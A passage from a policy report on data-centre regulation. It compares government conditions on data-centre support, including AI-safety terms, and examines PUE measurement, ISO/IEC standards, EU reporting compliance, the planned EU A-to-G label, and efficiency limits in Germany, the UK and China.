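The United States went furthest in attaching AI safety conditions to data-centre sites, but its policy lasted only six months. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, an executive order that President Biden signed in January 2025, directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for data centres that could train frontier models. In return, companies would have to match their electricity use with clean power, pay the full cost of their infrastructure so that other customers' bills did not rise, and ensure that a share of the chips they bought were US-made. They would also have to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards, and evaluate the national-security implications of the models they developed on the sites.

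President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before anyone had built a data centre under it. The order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, still offers federal land, along with faster environmental reviews and possible financial support. Projects qualify mainly by size, for example by needing more than 100 MW of new power or an investment of at least $500 million. The order has no clean-power condition and does not require companies to evaluate their models.

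Biden's conditions were set by a presidential order, so the next president could remove them and still offer the land. Signed leases might have kept the conditions in place longer, although a later government could still have declined to enforce them.

### The conditions side by side

The table shows what each scheme adds to existing law. The EU and Australian columns describe proposals, and the January 2025 order is no longer in force.

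| | EU Act, Articles 8–14 | UK Growth Zones | UK Covenant, strategic sites | Australian standards | US order, January 2025 | US order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Set by member states; grid support can count towards strategic status | Discount depends on location | Cover own energy costs; PUE of 1.3 for new sites | Fund new renewables, with exceptions; cut use under grid stress | Match use with clean power | None |
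| Water | Set by member states | None | Limit use of public supply; report yearly | Use water efficiently; help fund infrastructure | None specific | None |
| Local benefit | Can count towards strategic status | Mostly publicly funded | Local Benefit Plan; jobs and apprenticeships | Consult communities; support skills | Protect other customers' bills; labour standards | None |
| Supply chain | EU-made hardware can count towards strategic status | None | Favour UK suppliers | Invest in local capability (AI training) | Buy a share of US-made chips | None |
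| Security | Serving public security can count towards strategic status | None | Work with cyber agency; join exercises | Security controls for AI developers | Cyber, physical and supply-chain standards | Site security on military land |
| AI safety | None | None | None | Independent evaluation; incident reporting | Evaluate models for national security | None |

Energy conditions are common, but AI-safety conditions appear in only two columns. One covers a revoked order, and the other lists mainly general duties on AI companies. Local politics probably explains much of this difference. Residents notice higher bills, water shortages and gas turbines, and Clark and colleagues link the Covenant to growing local opposition. A model trained in a data centre may create risks for people anywhere, few of whom will take part in local planning meetings.

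### Is support a good moment to ask for safety commitments?

A government has the most influence over a developer before construction, when the developer still needs land and power and the government can refuse. Once the site is running, the government has given away most of what it had to offer. The support can also be worth far more than a safety commitment would cost. If a developer spent £5 million a year on independent evaluations of its models, the maximum saving of £80 million from a Growth Zone's electricity discount would cover this 16 times over.

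One difficulty is that the company asking for support often does not develop AI models. A property firm that wants a grid connection cannot promise to evaluate a model that a future tenant may train. But it could promise to put safety terms in its leases, and the tenant could pass them on to any customer that rents thousands of accelerators at once. Operators could also commit to keeping records and verifying AI companies' promises, two of the roles that Heim and others proposed for them. These arrangements could fail if any one party broke or did not enforce its contract, so the government would need the right to check the records itself.

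Developers may also respond to conditions by building elsewhere. Albanese has warned that legislating for every possible risk creates "the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether". The threat is most credible for training, which companies can do far from their users and which already costs much more in the UK than in the United States. If a safety condition drove a project to a country that imposed none, the UK would lose both the investment and any chance to inspect the site.

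But a company that leaves has to find power elsewhere, and in many places the wait for a grid connection is five to ten years. Few countries can offer a connection by 2028, which gives those that can an advantage.

Safety conditions also seem to cost too little to drive many developers away. Energy conditions become more expensive as a site grows, whereas evaluating a model costs about the same whether it was trained in a 100 MW data centre or a 1 GW one. A company willing to pay for 286 MW of wind turbines is unlikely to leave over the price of an evaluation, though it might leave for other reasons, such as to protect its trade secrets or avoid a delayed release. According to EconoTimes, the Australian government presents its safety duties as a way to attract investment, but governments have an incentive to describe their own policies favourably.

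There has been little chance to find out how many developers would really leave, because the American conditions lasted only six months, the Covenant is only weeks old and the Australian standards are not yet law.

Australia's November plan would avoid much of the problem because its duties depend on where a company operates rather than where it builds. If the law treats serving Australian customers as operating in Australia, a developer that trains its models in Texas would still have to comply or leave the Australian market. This approach suits evaluation and incident reporting, which concern the model wherever it runs.

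Conditional support is better suited to demands about the site itself. The host government could ask a developer to protect model weights from theft, admit inspectors, keep records of large training runs or reserve some compute for public evaluators. The Covenant's fifth test already includes similar requests for data centres to share information with the government and work with the National Cyber Security Centre. HM Treasury has not yet published the additional criteria for strategic sites, so it could still include these demands.

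## How data-centre efficiency is measured and standardised

HM Treasury wants new UK sites to meet a limit of 1.3 for power usage effectiveness (PUE), the measure that most efficiency rules for data centres rely on. PUE measures a site's energy overheads, but not how much computing the IT equipment does with the energy it uses.

### How operators calculate PUE

The Green Grid, an industry group, developed power usage effectiveness (PUE) in 2006. PUE became a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 2016, and they published a second edition in January 2026. The final proof of that edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2025), defines PUE as the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Both figures are in kilowatt-hours and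 cover the same 12 months, so an operator cannot report only the winter, when cooling takes less energy.

The total usually comes from the utility meter, where electricity enters the site, plus anything the site generates for itself. The operator has a choice of where to measure IT energy:

- In Category 1, the meter sits at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the equipment that keeps servers running when the mains fails.
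- In Category 2, it sits further along, at the output of the units that distribute power to the racks.
- In Category 3, it sits at the servers themselves, for example in the power strip inside a rack.

Cables and transformers between the UPS and the servers lose some electricity, so a site's PUE rises as the meter moves closer to the servers. Suppose a site draws 13 MW in total, 10 MW leaves the UPS and 9.7 MW reaches the servers. Its PUE is 1.30 measured at the UPS (Category 1) and 1.34 measured at the servers (Category 3). ISO/IEC therefore require operators to state the category, and recommend Category 2 or 3 for anyone reporting a PUE of 1.15 or less.

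The European Commission's July 2026 draft of its data-centre label moved the point at which IT energy is measured from the distribution units to the racks. The law firm Linklaters predicts in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) that this will improve PUE values. But the change should worsen PUE, which is total energy divided by IT energy, because a meter at the rack records less IT energy while the total stays the same.

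Operators also have to count the electricity used to produce cooling they buy from outside. If a chilled-water supplier uses 0.2 kWh of electricity for each kWh of heat it removes, the data centre adds that electricity to its total. If the operator does not know the supplier's figure, it must assume 0.4. For a site that gets all its cooling this way, using 0.4 instead of 0.2 raises the PUE by about 0.2.

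PUE excludes losses in on-site power generation, so a data centre that burns gas in an inefficient turbine can have the same PUE as one that runs on hydropower from the grid.

### Where PUE misleads

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how five changes could affect a site with 10 MW of IT power and 3 MW of overhead.

| | IT power (MW) | Overhead (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
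| Starting point | 10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 1.30 |
| Better servers do the same work | 8.0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 1.35 |
| Warmer rooms make server fans work harder | 10.3 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 1.26 |
| Liquid cooling replaces most server fans | 9.2 | 2.8 | 12.0 | 1.30 |
| Customers fill only 40% of the site | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.45 |
| A heat pump sends waste heat to nearby homes | 10.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 1.40 |

With better servers, the site uses 17% less electricity for the same work, but its PUE gets worse because IT power falls faster than overhead. Similarly, an operator that leaves unused servers switched on will often have a better PUE than one that turns them off.

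Server fans cause a similar problem. They cool the chips, but ISO/IEC count fans and pumps inside a rack as IT equipment. When an operator lets the rooms get warmer, the chillers use less energy and the server fans use more, so some of the cooling energy is counted as IT energy instead of overhead. In the table, PUE improves to 1.26 although the site saves no energy.

Running data centres at warmer temperatures usually saves some energy. In 2023, Singapore, where outside air is rarely cool enough to help with cooling, published SS 697, a standard for tropical data centres that guides operators in running their equipment at 26°C or above. The government expects each extra degree to save 2% to 5% of cooling energy. An operator following the standard would need to check the site's total electricity use, since PUE alone would exaggerate the gain.

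Liquid cooling makes most server fans unnecessary, which cuts IT power, so a site can save a megawatt without any change in its PUE. The position of the pumps also affects PUE. A pump inside the rack can count as IT equipment in Category 1, but Category 3 counts only the IT equipment itself.

PUE is also worse in a half-empty building because some overhead is fixed. The example assumes a fixed overhead of 1 MW, plus 0.2 MW for each megawatt of IT power. *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases, reports that a site designed for a PUE of 1.3 frequently runs at 1.4, partly because it is not full from the first day. New UK sites take an average of seven years to build up their demand, so even a well-designed one may have a poor PUE for years.

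Backup equipment also adds overhead. According to eu-LISA, a site built to keep running through any single failure will generally be less efficient than a similar one with less backup equipment. A hospital might reasonably accept the lower efficiency for the sake of reliability.

### Can PUE compare one site with another?

Climate makes it difficult to compare efficiency between sites. eu-LISA compared Toulouse in south-western France with Strasbourg in the north-east using cooling degree days, which add up how far and for how long the outside temperature exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 18°C, Strasbourg had a third fewer cooling degree days than Toulouse over five years. The same building, run equally well, would therefore need less mechanical cooling in Strasbourg.

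ISO/IEC state that power usage effectiveness (PUE) "shall not be used to compare different data centres", because of differences in weather, equipment, utilisation and backup. Many governments nonetheless want to use it for comparison. The European Commission (2026) expects its rating scheme to make it easier to compare data centres in the same region. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objects that the scheme applies the same scale in Finland and southern Spain. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, Peters (2026) adds that an accompanying document puts PUE in the context of local weather but does not change a site's grade.

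Whether this is unfair depends on what the grade is for. Anyone judging a company's cooling design should correct for climate, but anyone deciding where to build should not, because a data centre uses more electricity in a hot place. Investors and officials are likely to use the grade for both purposes.

PUE is still useful for distinguishing very good sites from very bad ones. eu-LISA gives a global average of 1.54 for 2025, about 2 for data centres that companies run for their own use, and under 1.15 for the best sites of the largest cloud companies. Differences in fans and meter positions could easily explain a gap between 1.26 and 1.30, but not one between 1.15 and 2. At 1.15, overhead is only 13% of the site's electricity, so most further savings have to come from the IT equipment, whose efficiency PUE does not measure.

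### Water, renewable energy and waste heat

PUE belongs to a series of standards, ISO/IEC 30134, that defines eight measures in all. The table lists the other seven.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Water use (m³) ÷ IT energy (MWh) | Water that power stations use to supply the site |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy ÷ total energy | Whether the wind blew when the site needed power |
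| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Energy reused off site ÷ total energy | Whether the site could have used less to begin with |
| Cooling efficiency ratio (CER) | Heat removed ÷ electricity for cooling | Everything except cooling |
| Carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) | Carbon emissions ÷ IT energy | What the computing achieved |
| Server energy efficiency (ITEEsv) | Servers' maximum benchmark performance ÷ their power | How heavily customers use the servers |
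| Server utilisation (ITEUsv) | Average share of server capacity in use | Whether the work is worth doing |

Improving one measure can make another worse. Many sites save electricity by evaporating water for cooling. A site with 10 MW of IT power uses 87,600 MWh of IT energy a year, so a WUE of 1.0 means 87,600 cubic metres of water and a WUE of 0.1 means 8,760. If the operator switches to chillers to save water, the site's PUE rises. Peters rightly complains that the EU's rating pushes companies into this trade-off, but the trade-off exists whether or not anybody measures it. The best choice depends on the location. Evaporating water makes more sense in a rainy region with coal power than in a dry one with plenty of solar. Anyone designing a single combined score would have to decide how much electricity a cubic metre of water is worth.

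The heat pump in the earlier example uses 1 MW to warm water for nearby homes, and may save more energy in their boilers than it uses. ISO/IEC still count the pump's electricity in the site's total, which raises PUE to 1.40, and require the operator to report ERF alongside it. According to Linklaters, the Commission's July draft instead let operators deduct the energy they use to upgrade waste heat. The same site could therefore have a different PUE under each method. Most conventional data centres have an ERF close to zero, while sites connected to district heating report about 0.3 to 0.6.

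A data centre's renewable energy factor (REF) depends heavily on certificates called guarantees of origin, which EU rules let operators count. Each certificate shows that someone generated a given amount of renewable electricity. A data centre can buy enough of them to reach a REF of 100% and still run on gas-fired power on a windless night.

### Useful work per unit of energy

Ideally, a regulator would know how much useful work a data centre does with each kilowatt-hour. PUE falls well short of measuring this, as eu-LISA's example of an average company data centre shows. About 60% of the electricity reaches the IT equipment, 30% of that reaches the processors, and the processors are 80% utilised, so by this reckoning only about 15% of the electricity goes into computing. The site's PUE is 1.67, and even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would raise the share only to 24%. The rest is not all waste, since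 memory and storage do necessary work. AI servers also send a much larger share of their power to the chips that do the calculations.

Measuring useful work is manageable when the tasks are alike. For example, a bank could count card payments per kilowatt-hour. eu-LISA describes the general problem as "still unsolved", and AI makes it harder in several ways.

Computing work has no obvious unit. The number of operations a chip can perform per second depends on the number format, as China's compute target shows. Work can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, but a model that uses 5,000 tokens to solve a problem would then count as doing 100 times as much work as one that solves the same problem in 50.

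Companies also differ in which energy they include. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) compares figures that Google and the French developer Mistral published in 2025. Google reported that a median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 0.26 millilitres of water. It included idle backup machines and cooling but not training. Mistral reported 1.14 grams and 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, in an analysis that also covered the manufacture and transport of hardware. Mistral's figures are 38 times as high for carbon and 173 times as high for water, but readers cannot tell from them which model is more efficient because the two companies counted different things.

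The quality of the output is even harder to measure. An answer that takes a lot of energy may save a researcher a month of work, which makes it more useful than a wrong answer that takes little. A standards committee can agree on where to put a meter, but it has no neutral way to compare the value of a poem, a medical diagnosis and a piece of software.

The EU has tried to measure how much work servers can do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which created the EU's database of data centres, requires operators to add up their new servers' scores on the SERT benchmark. Where a score is missing, they can estimate it from a table of central processors. Officials can probably learn little about AI servers from these figures, because accelerators do most of the computing in those servers. The EU's data-centre label does not yet cover the efficiency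 of IT equipment. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised an early draft for this omission, and Linklaters reports that the Commission may consider adding it in a review due by the end of 2028.

### New work on measuring AI's energy use

Several groups are now trying to measure the energy use of AI models rather than buildings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publishes an AI Energy Score, which gives models a star rating based on the energy GPUs use to answer 1,000 queries. The score makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out the energy used by cooling and the rest of the server.

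A working group at the engineering association IEEE is writing a broader standard, P7100, for the environmental impact of AI training and inference. Tanner and colleagues call it one of the first attempts to set measures for individual models and workloads. It would also separate AI computing from general computing, which the ISO/IEC 30134 series does not do.

*A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts* (Kneese and Strubell, 2025) proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology build a database of AI uses, modelled on the government's list of occupations. Companies would report what share of their resources went to each use, without identifying individual users. The paper argues that reporting must be mandatory because voluntary reports have not produced enough data. Its aim is environmental, but the database would also be one of the few sources showing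 what people use AI compute for. The accuracy of the data would depend on companies classifying their customers' requests honestly.

### Who writes the standards

An international standard is a document in which experts agree on a common way of doing something, such as measuring energy. The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, which send experts to technical committees. A joint ISO and IEC committee on sustainability, IT and data centres wrote the standard for power usage effectiveness (PUE), and the American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. The standard is voluntary, and the series it belongs to sets no limits or targets, so the committee can define PUE without agreeing on whether a PUE of 1.3 is good enough.

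The European standards body CENELEC publishes a parallel series, EN 50600. The part on PUE, *Information technology* (2016), corresponds to the ISO/IEC text. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, issues its own recommendations, including L.1300 on good practice for green data centres. These are also voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

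Legislation is the most direct way to make an efficiency standard binding. The European Commission's 2024 regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to measure their total energy using EN 50600-4-2 "or equivalent", and their IT energy using Category 1. Operators must also keep a record of their meters for at least ten years. The engineers who wrote EN 50600-4-2 could not enforce it, but operators across the EU must now use their method or an equivalent by law. Because the regulation cites the standard without a date, a later revision by the committee could change what operators must do without a new vote by politicians.

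A standard can also become binding through a contract. eu-LISA advises organisations that commission a data centre to specify its PUE, state exactly how they will measure it, and include large financial penalties if the site misses that figure in operation. A builder that agreed to a PUE of 1.3 on these terms would owe money for exceeding it, even in a country with no efficiency law. Governments are large customers, so they can spread a standard this way without legislation.

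Lenders can also push companies to earn a good grade. Linklaters expects banks and investors to use the EU label when they decide which projects qualify for green finance. If a good grade cut the interest rate on a €500 million loan by 0.1 percentage points, the borrower would save €500,000 a year. Its finance director would probably insist on earning the grade, even though no law would require it.

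### Energy standards and AI safety standards

A company may advertise that its data centre meets international standards without explaining what they cover. It matters which standards the company means, because they cover very different things.

| What the standard covers | Examples | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | ISO/IEC 30134; EN 50600-4-2 | The operator calculated its figures in an agreed way |
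| Managing a facility | Other parts of EN 50600; ISO 50001 on energy management; SS 697 | The operator follows certain practices for power, cooling or energy use |
| Managing AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation has procedures for managing its AI systems |

The word "security" is especially easy to misread. In CENELEC's *prEN 50600-2-2:2026* (2026), a draft standard for power supply, the section on unauthorised access covers the power equipment and any devices that somebody might attach to it. Following it would not stop a hacker from copying a model's weights over the network. Even compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 shows only that an organisation has a management system, and a company could comply without any of its models passing a test for dangerous abilities.

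Data-centre standards measure almost nothing about the computing done inside the building. Under the European Commission's regulation, operators report floor area, energy, water, temperatures, refrigerants, storage capacity and data traffic, among other things. No field records whether the servers contain accelerators or whether a customer is training a model. A site that stores old bank records and one that trains a frontier model could both correctly report 20 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2.

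### Are common measures a first step towards cooperation on compute?

Some officials hope that shared measures will help countries work together. At a 2025 meeting described in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, participants called for harmonised reporting across Latin America and closer links between national regulators and global standards bodies. They were discussing energy and emissions, but the argument can extend to AI compute. Countries cannot agree to limit or report something unless they measure it in the same way, and standards committees already give rival governments a place to settle technical questions. China and the EU disagree about much else, but both classify data centres by PUE.

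PUE is the wrong measure for an agreement on AI compute because it is a ratio and does not show how much computing a site does. A 1 MW site and a 1 GW site can both score 1.2. Such an agreement would need to count accelerators or operations and distinguish AI from other work. IEEE's P7100 is closer to this than any standard in the ISO/IEC 30134 series, although its purpose is still environmental.

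Sharing a method is also much easier than sharing data. The EU has a common method, a common database and a common legal system, but the European Commission's regulation gives each member state access only to the data on sites in its own territory, and the public sees only totals and averages. France cannot look up an individual data centre in Germany, so the United States and China are unlikely to share such data with each other just because they agree on a formula. Standards also change slowly. Ten years passed between the first and second editions of the PUE standard, while AI chips improve by roughly a third each year.

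The meters used to track data-centre efficiency may be more useful for international cooperation than the efficiency metrics themselves. Meters at every rack could help an inspector check how heavily a cluster of accelerators was used during a particular month. A government would need access to detailed readings as well as the annual total, and a foreign inspector would need the host country's permission to see them.

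## What efficiency laws require and how well they are followed

Efficiency laws for data centres differ mainly in what happens to a site that wastes energy. They take four forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- A duty to report makes operators tell the authorities how much energy and water they use. An operator complies by sending in the figures, however bad they are.
- A public label turns the figures into a grade that customers and lenders can see.
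- A negotiated target gives a company a benefit, usually a lower tax, if it improves by an agreed amount.
- A minimum performance standard sets a limit that a site must meet in order to be built or to operate.

Suppose an old data centre has a PUE of 2.0. Current EU rules only require the operator to report this figure. The planned EU label would give the site a G, the lowest grade. The UK's negotiated target is a 14.5% improvement by 2030, which the operator could meet by lowering its PUE to 1.71. Germany's 2023 law set a limit of 1.5 from July 2027.

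This ranking assumes that governments enforce each kind of law equally well. If nobody checks whether data centres comply with a limit, it could easily achieve less than a label that banks take seriously.

### How many data centres report in the EU

Data centres in the EU with at least 500 kW of IT power must report every year to a European database. Operators first reported in 2024, using figures for 2023. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants wrote, found that 770 sites had reported.

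IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* puts the share of eligible sites that reported at about 36%, while the consultants' own table gives 35% of an estimated 2,199. Neither figure is really a compliance rate, because the 2,199 includes data centres of all sizes, and nobody knows how many exceed the 500 kW reporting threshold. Only 608 of the 770 sites that reported were definitely above it, and some of the others reported voluntarily or because of a stricter national law. Counting only those 608, the compliance rate was 28% if all 2,199 sites had to report and 55% if only half did.

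Reporting also varied widely between countries:

| | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Germany, France and the Netherlands accounted for 72% of the sites that reported, so any EU average mostly describes these three countries. Six member states provided no usable data.

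Governments caused some of the gaps. Ireland, for example, struggled to set up a system for collecting the data. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* also found no known consequences for operators that failed to report. The foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, notes that operators can keep their figures from the public by treating them as trade secrets, although they must still send them to the authorities.

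### Operators who cannot see their tenants' equipment

Many operators do not have all the information the law asks for. Over half of the reporting sites were colocation data centres, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The operator can meter the electricity going to a customer's racks but may not know what the servers can do, and the contract may forbid it from sharing what it does know.

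Dietrich and Rahkonen (2025), in *EU EED labeling scheme*, report that two colocation operators got server and storage capacities from fewer than 5% of their tenants, and could not check the figures they received. Both authors work for the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres. The institute proposes that whoever runs the IT equipment should report its capacity directly to the authorities, under an anonymous identifier.

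This is a sensible change, since a landlord should not be held responsible for equipment it does not own. It would also create many more reporting companies, some with only a few racks, so regulators would need to set a minimum size. But tenants' secrecy does not explain why a site fails to report its total electricity use, which the operator can read from its own meter. In the Netherlands, 27% of the sites that reported, with 48% of the reported floor space, left out their total and IT energy use, so nobody can calculate their PUE (Uptime Institute, 2025).

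### Errors in the data

The consultants judged the data from about 77% of the sites in the first round to be reliable. They checked, for example, how many hours a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Some sites would have needed more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

The figures for IT capacity are especially doubtful. Half of the sites reported less than 1.3 MW, but the average was 17 MW. The roughly 720 sites that gave a capacity would together have about 12 GW, as much as the whole EU is thought to have. The average site also used 15.5 million kWh of IT energy a year, which is a steady 1.8 MW, or about a tenth of the average reported capacity. A few operators probably entered watts instead of kilowatts.

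A mistake like this hardly affects PUE, which operators calculate from energy use. It matters much more to anyone using the database to find out how much computing capacity Europe has.

### What the reported averages show

The average PUE in the first round was 1.36. The consultants weighted it by electricity use, so a few very large sites count for more than hundreds of small ones. The most common PUE among individual sites was between 1.6 and 1.9. Larger sites overhead less but used more water:

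| IT capacity | Average PUE | Average water use (m³ per MWh of IT energy) |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 1.63 | 0.19 |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| 1–2 MW | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| 2–10 MW | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Over 10 MW | 1.21 | 0.70 |

The reported average for the smallest sites may be too favourable, because most sites below 500 kW did not have to report and the consultants suspect that those that volunteered were more ambitious than the rest. The same could be true of larger sites. When a law has no known penalty, an operator with a PUE of 2.2 has more reason not to report than one with a PUE of 1.2, so the true average is probably somewhat worse than 1.36.

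eu-LISA gives the same average PUE in its 2026 factsheet, but an average water use of 0.32 m³ per MWh, compared with 0.58 in the first round. Operators are unlikely to have cut their water use by 45% so quickly. A more likely explanation is that different sites reported, or that some corrected their mistakes. Until the same sites report for several years, changes in the average will say little about whether data centres are improving.

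### The EU's A-to-G label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give every site above the threshold a label like those on fridges. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times. That period was due to end around 21 November unless either asked for more time, and the outcome was still unclear in early December.

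Each site would get one grade for energy and another for water. Under the July draft, which Linklaters describes, an A for energy requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and a site above 1.90 gets a G. An A for water requires 0.10 litres or less per kWh of IT energy, and a site above 1.00 gets a G. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), an earlier draft with the same scale, sets the PUE limit at 1.25 for a B and 1.35 for a C. A site with the EU's average PUE of 1.36 would just miss a C, while the average site over 10 MW would get a B.

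The database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, and each would be valid for a year. Smaller data centres and those still under construction could join voluntarily, while sites that support defence or civil protection would be exempt. The labels would also show where a site gets its energy, whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid and whether it is ready to reuse waste heat.

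Industry also complains about how low-emission energy is measured. Peters objects to a new measure that counts renewables and nuclear power but leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and electricity from batteries. Leaving out batteries is easier to defend than leaving out geothermal energy, because a battery only stores electricity, which may have come from a coal plant.

A bigger problem is that operators would supply the figures for their own grades, and the regulation would not require an audit. The Commission would only consider partial auditing or certification in a review due by the end of 2028. Publishing the grades could still improve the data, since operators would have a good reason to correct mistakes that lowered their grades, such as a figure entered in the wrong unit, but no such reason to correct mistakes that raised them.

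A site that does not report also avoids the bad publicity of a poor label. Customers could treat a missing label as a bad sign, but only if most sites have labels. Public bodies could help by refusing to rent space in data centres without one.

### The plan for minimum standards

The EU is also considering limits that every data centre would have to meet. The Commission opened a public consultation that runs from 21 September to 14 December 2026, and it plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on it, so binding limits are unlikely before 2028.

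In June 2025, consultants who had studied possible values suggested a maximum PUE of 1.5 by 2030 for sites operating before 2027, with separate design limits for newer ones. They also suggested a limit on water use. *Data centre 'minimum performance standards' under spotlight in Europe* (Jones, 2025) reports that they would have required all data centres to use 100% renewable energy by 2030. These were only proposals, and the Commission started a new study in January 2026 to develop the standards.

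Companies have four main objections:

- The data are too poor. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a group of operators that have set their own efficiency targets, called them "incomplete, inconsistent and in places simply wrong", as Jones reports. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2025) calls standards at this stage premature.
- The limits could force too many sites to rebuild at once. Dietrich and Rahkonen estimate that a PUE limit of 1.5 would affect over 600 sites, with at least 40% of Europe's data-centre space.
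- The same limit is harder to meet in a hot or dry region. The Pact wants a sliding scale that takes account of climate and water scarcity.
- The Commission is moving too fast. eco's *Joint industry statement on the European Commission's work on Minimum Performance Standards* (2026), which four associations signed, asks for a pause until operators have reported for several years. It also criticises the new study for planning only six to eight interviews.

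The Commission is acting mainly because data centres' electricity use is growing quickly. It expects EU capacity to rise from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW by 2030, according to The Irish Times, and this could keep fossil-fuel plants running for longer. Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025) describes the limits as technically feasible across the EU, based on data from 748 sites. Older and smaller sites could gain most, for example by separating hot and cold air. The institute, which helped to write the proposals, also warns that improving a site after it opens costs much more than building it well.

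The complaint about data is largely justified for existing sites. A regulator that does not know how many data centres have a PUE above 1.5 cannot know how many it would force to rebuild or close. The 40% estimate has the same weakness, because Dietrich and Rahkonen extrapolated it from data they consider inadequate. The Uptime Institute (2025) suggests a looser limit in 2030 and the full one in 2034, which would give owners time to improve sites when cooling equipment needs replacing anyway.

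A site that had to improve would make substantial savings. For example, a site with 2 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.7 draws 3.4 MW. Cutting its PUE to 1.5 would save 0.4 MW, or about 3,500 MWh a year. At €100 per MWh, that is €350,000 a year, so a €2 million upgrade would pay for itself in about six years.

The case for waiting is much weaker for new sites. If the Commission's forecast is right, more than half of the EU's capacity in 2030 will have been built since 2025. Every year of delay lets companies build more data centres that will run for decades without a limit. Even Dietrich and Rahkonen accept the design limits for sites that open from 2027. The EU could therefore regulate new data centres first and collect better data before it sets limits for old ones.

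The Commission's timetable does not make this distinction. Oddly, the Commission also plans to propose the law more than six months before the study should finish. According to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, the study runs for about 24 months from the end of January 2026, so it should finish in early 2028.

### Limits in Germany, the UK and China

National governments have acted ahead of the EU. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set minimum standards, the UK negotiates targets with companies, and China combines limits for new sites with a target for the national average. The German figures below are from the original Act, before later amendments.

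| | Germany | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sites | PUE of 1.2 for sites opening from July 2026 | No separate limit in the agreement | PUE of 1.25 for large sites, 1.2 in national computing hubs |
| Existing sites | PUE of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030 | 14.5% improvement by 2030 | National average below 1.5 by the end of 2025 |
| If a site falls short | It breaks the law | The company can lose a tax discount | Officials can refuse a new project |

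Germany's Act as passed requires new sites to reach a PUE of 1.2, though the consultants' 2025 report, citing a draft, gives the limit as 1.3. New sites have two years after opening to comply, so a data centre that opened in July 2026 would have until July 2028. The first limit for older sites applies only from July 2027. The PUE limits have therefore had no measurable effect yet. Germany has the highest reporting rate of any large EU country, possibly because its national law also requires sites to report, starting at 300 kW instead of the EU's 500 kW.

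The Act's rules on waste heat may be harder to meet. Sites that open from July 2026 must reuse 10% of their energy, rising to 15% for those that open from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. At 20%, a site with 10 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 would have to find a use for an average of 2.4 MW of heat, or about 21,000 MWh a year. That would heat 1,750 homes if each needed 12 MWh a year, but homes need little heat in summer. eu-LISA puts average energy reuse in the EU at 2%. In the first round of EU reporting, 67 sites reported reusing any heat.

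In the UK, companies that sign a Climate Change Agreement get a discount on a business energy tax in return for meeting efficiency targets. A company that misses its target can keep the discount by paying a fee for the shortfall. Nobody can tell yet whether the sector will meet its 2030 target.

A company could also achieve much of the improvement without upgrading anything. In the earlier example of a site with 10 MW of IT capacity, PUE fell from 1.45 to 1.30 as the building went from 40% full to full. That 10% improvement is more than two-thirds of the target, but the site's electricity use more than doubled.

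China's national target was easy to meet. When the government announced it in July 2024, officials had already reported an average PUE of 1.48 for 2023. The limits for new sites are much stricter, and lower than most European data centres achieve. They are also easier to enforce than an average because officials can apply them before construction starts. However, officials approving a project can only judge the PUE that the developer promises, and half-empty sites often end up with a higher one. Because so many of China's new data centres are idle, the gap between promised and actual PUE could be large.

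China's average is also hard to compare with the EU's because it depends on how officials weight the sites. A nearly empty data centre uses little electricity, so it has little effect on an energy-weighted average but counts as much as a full one in a simple average.

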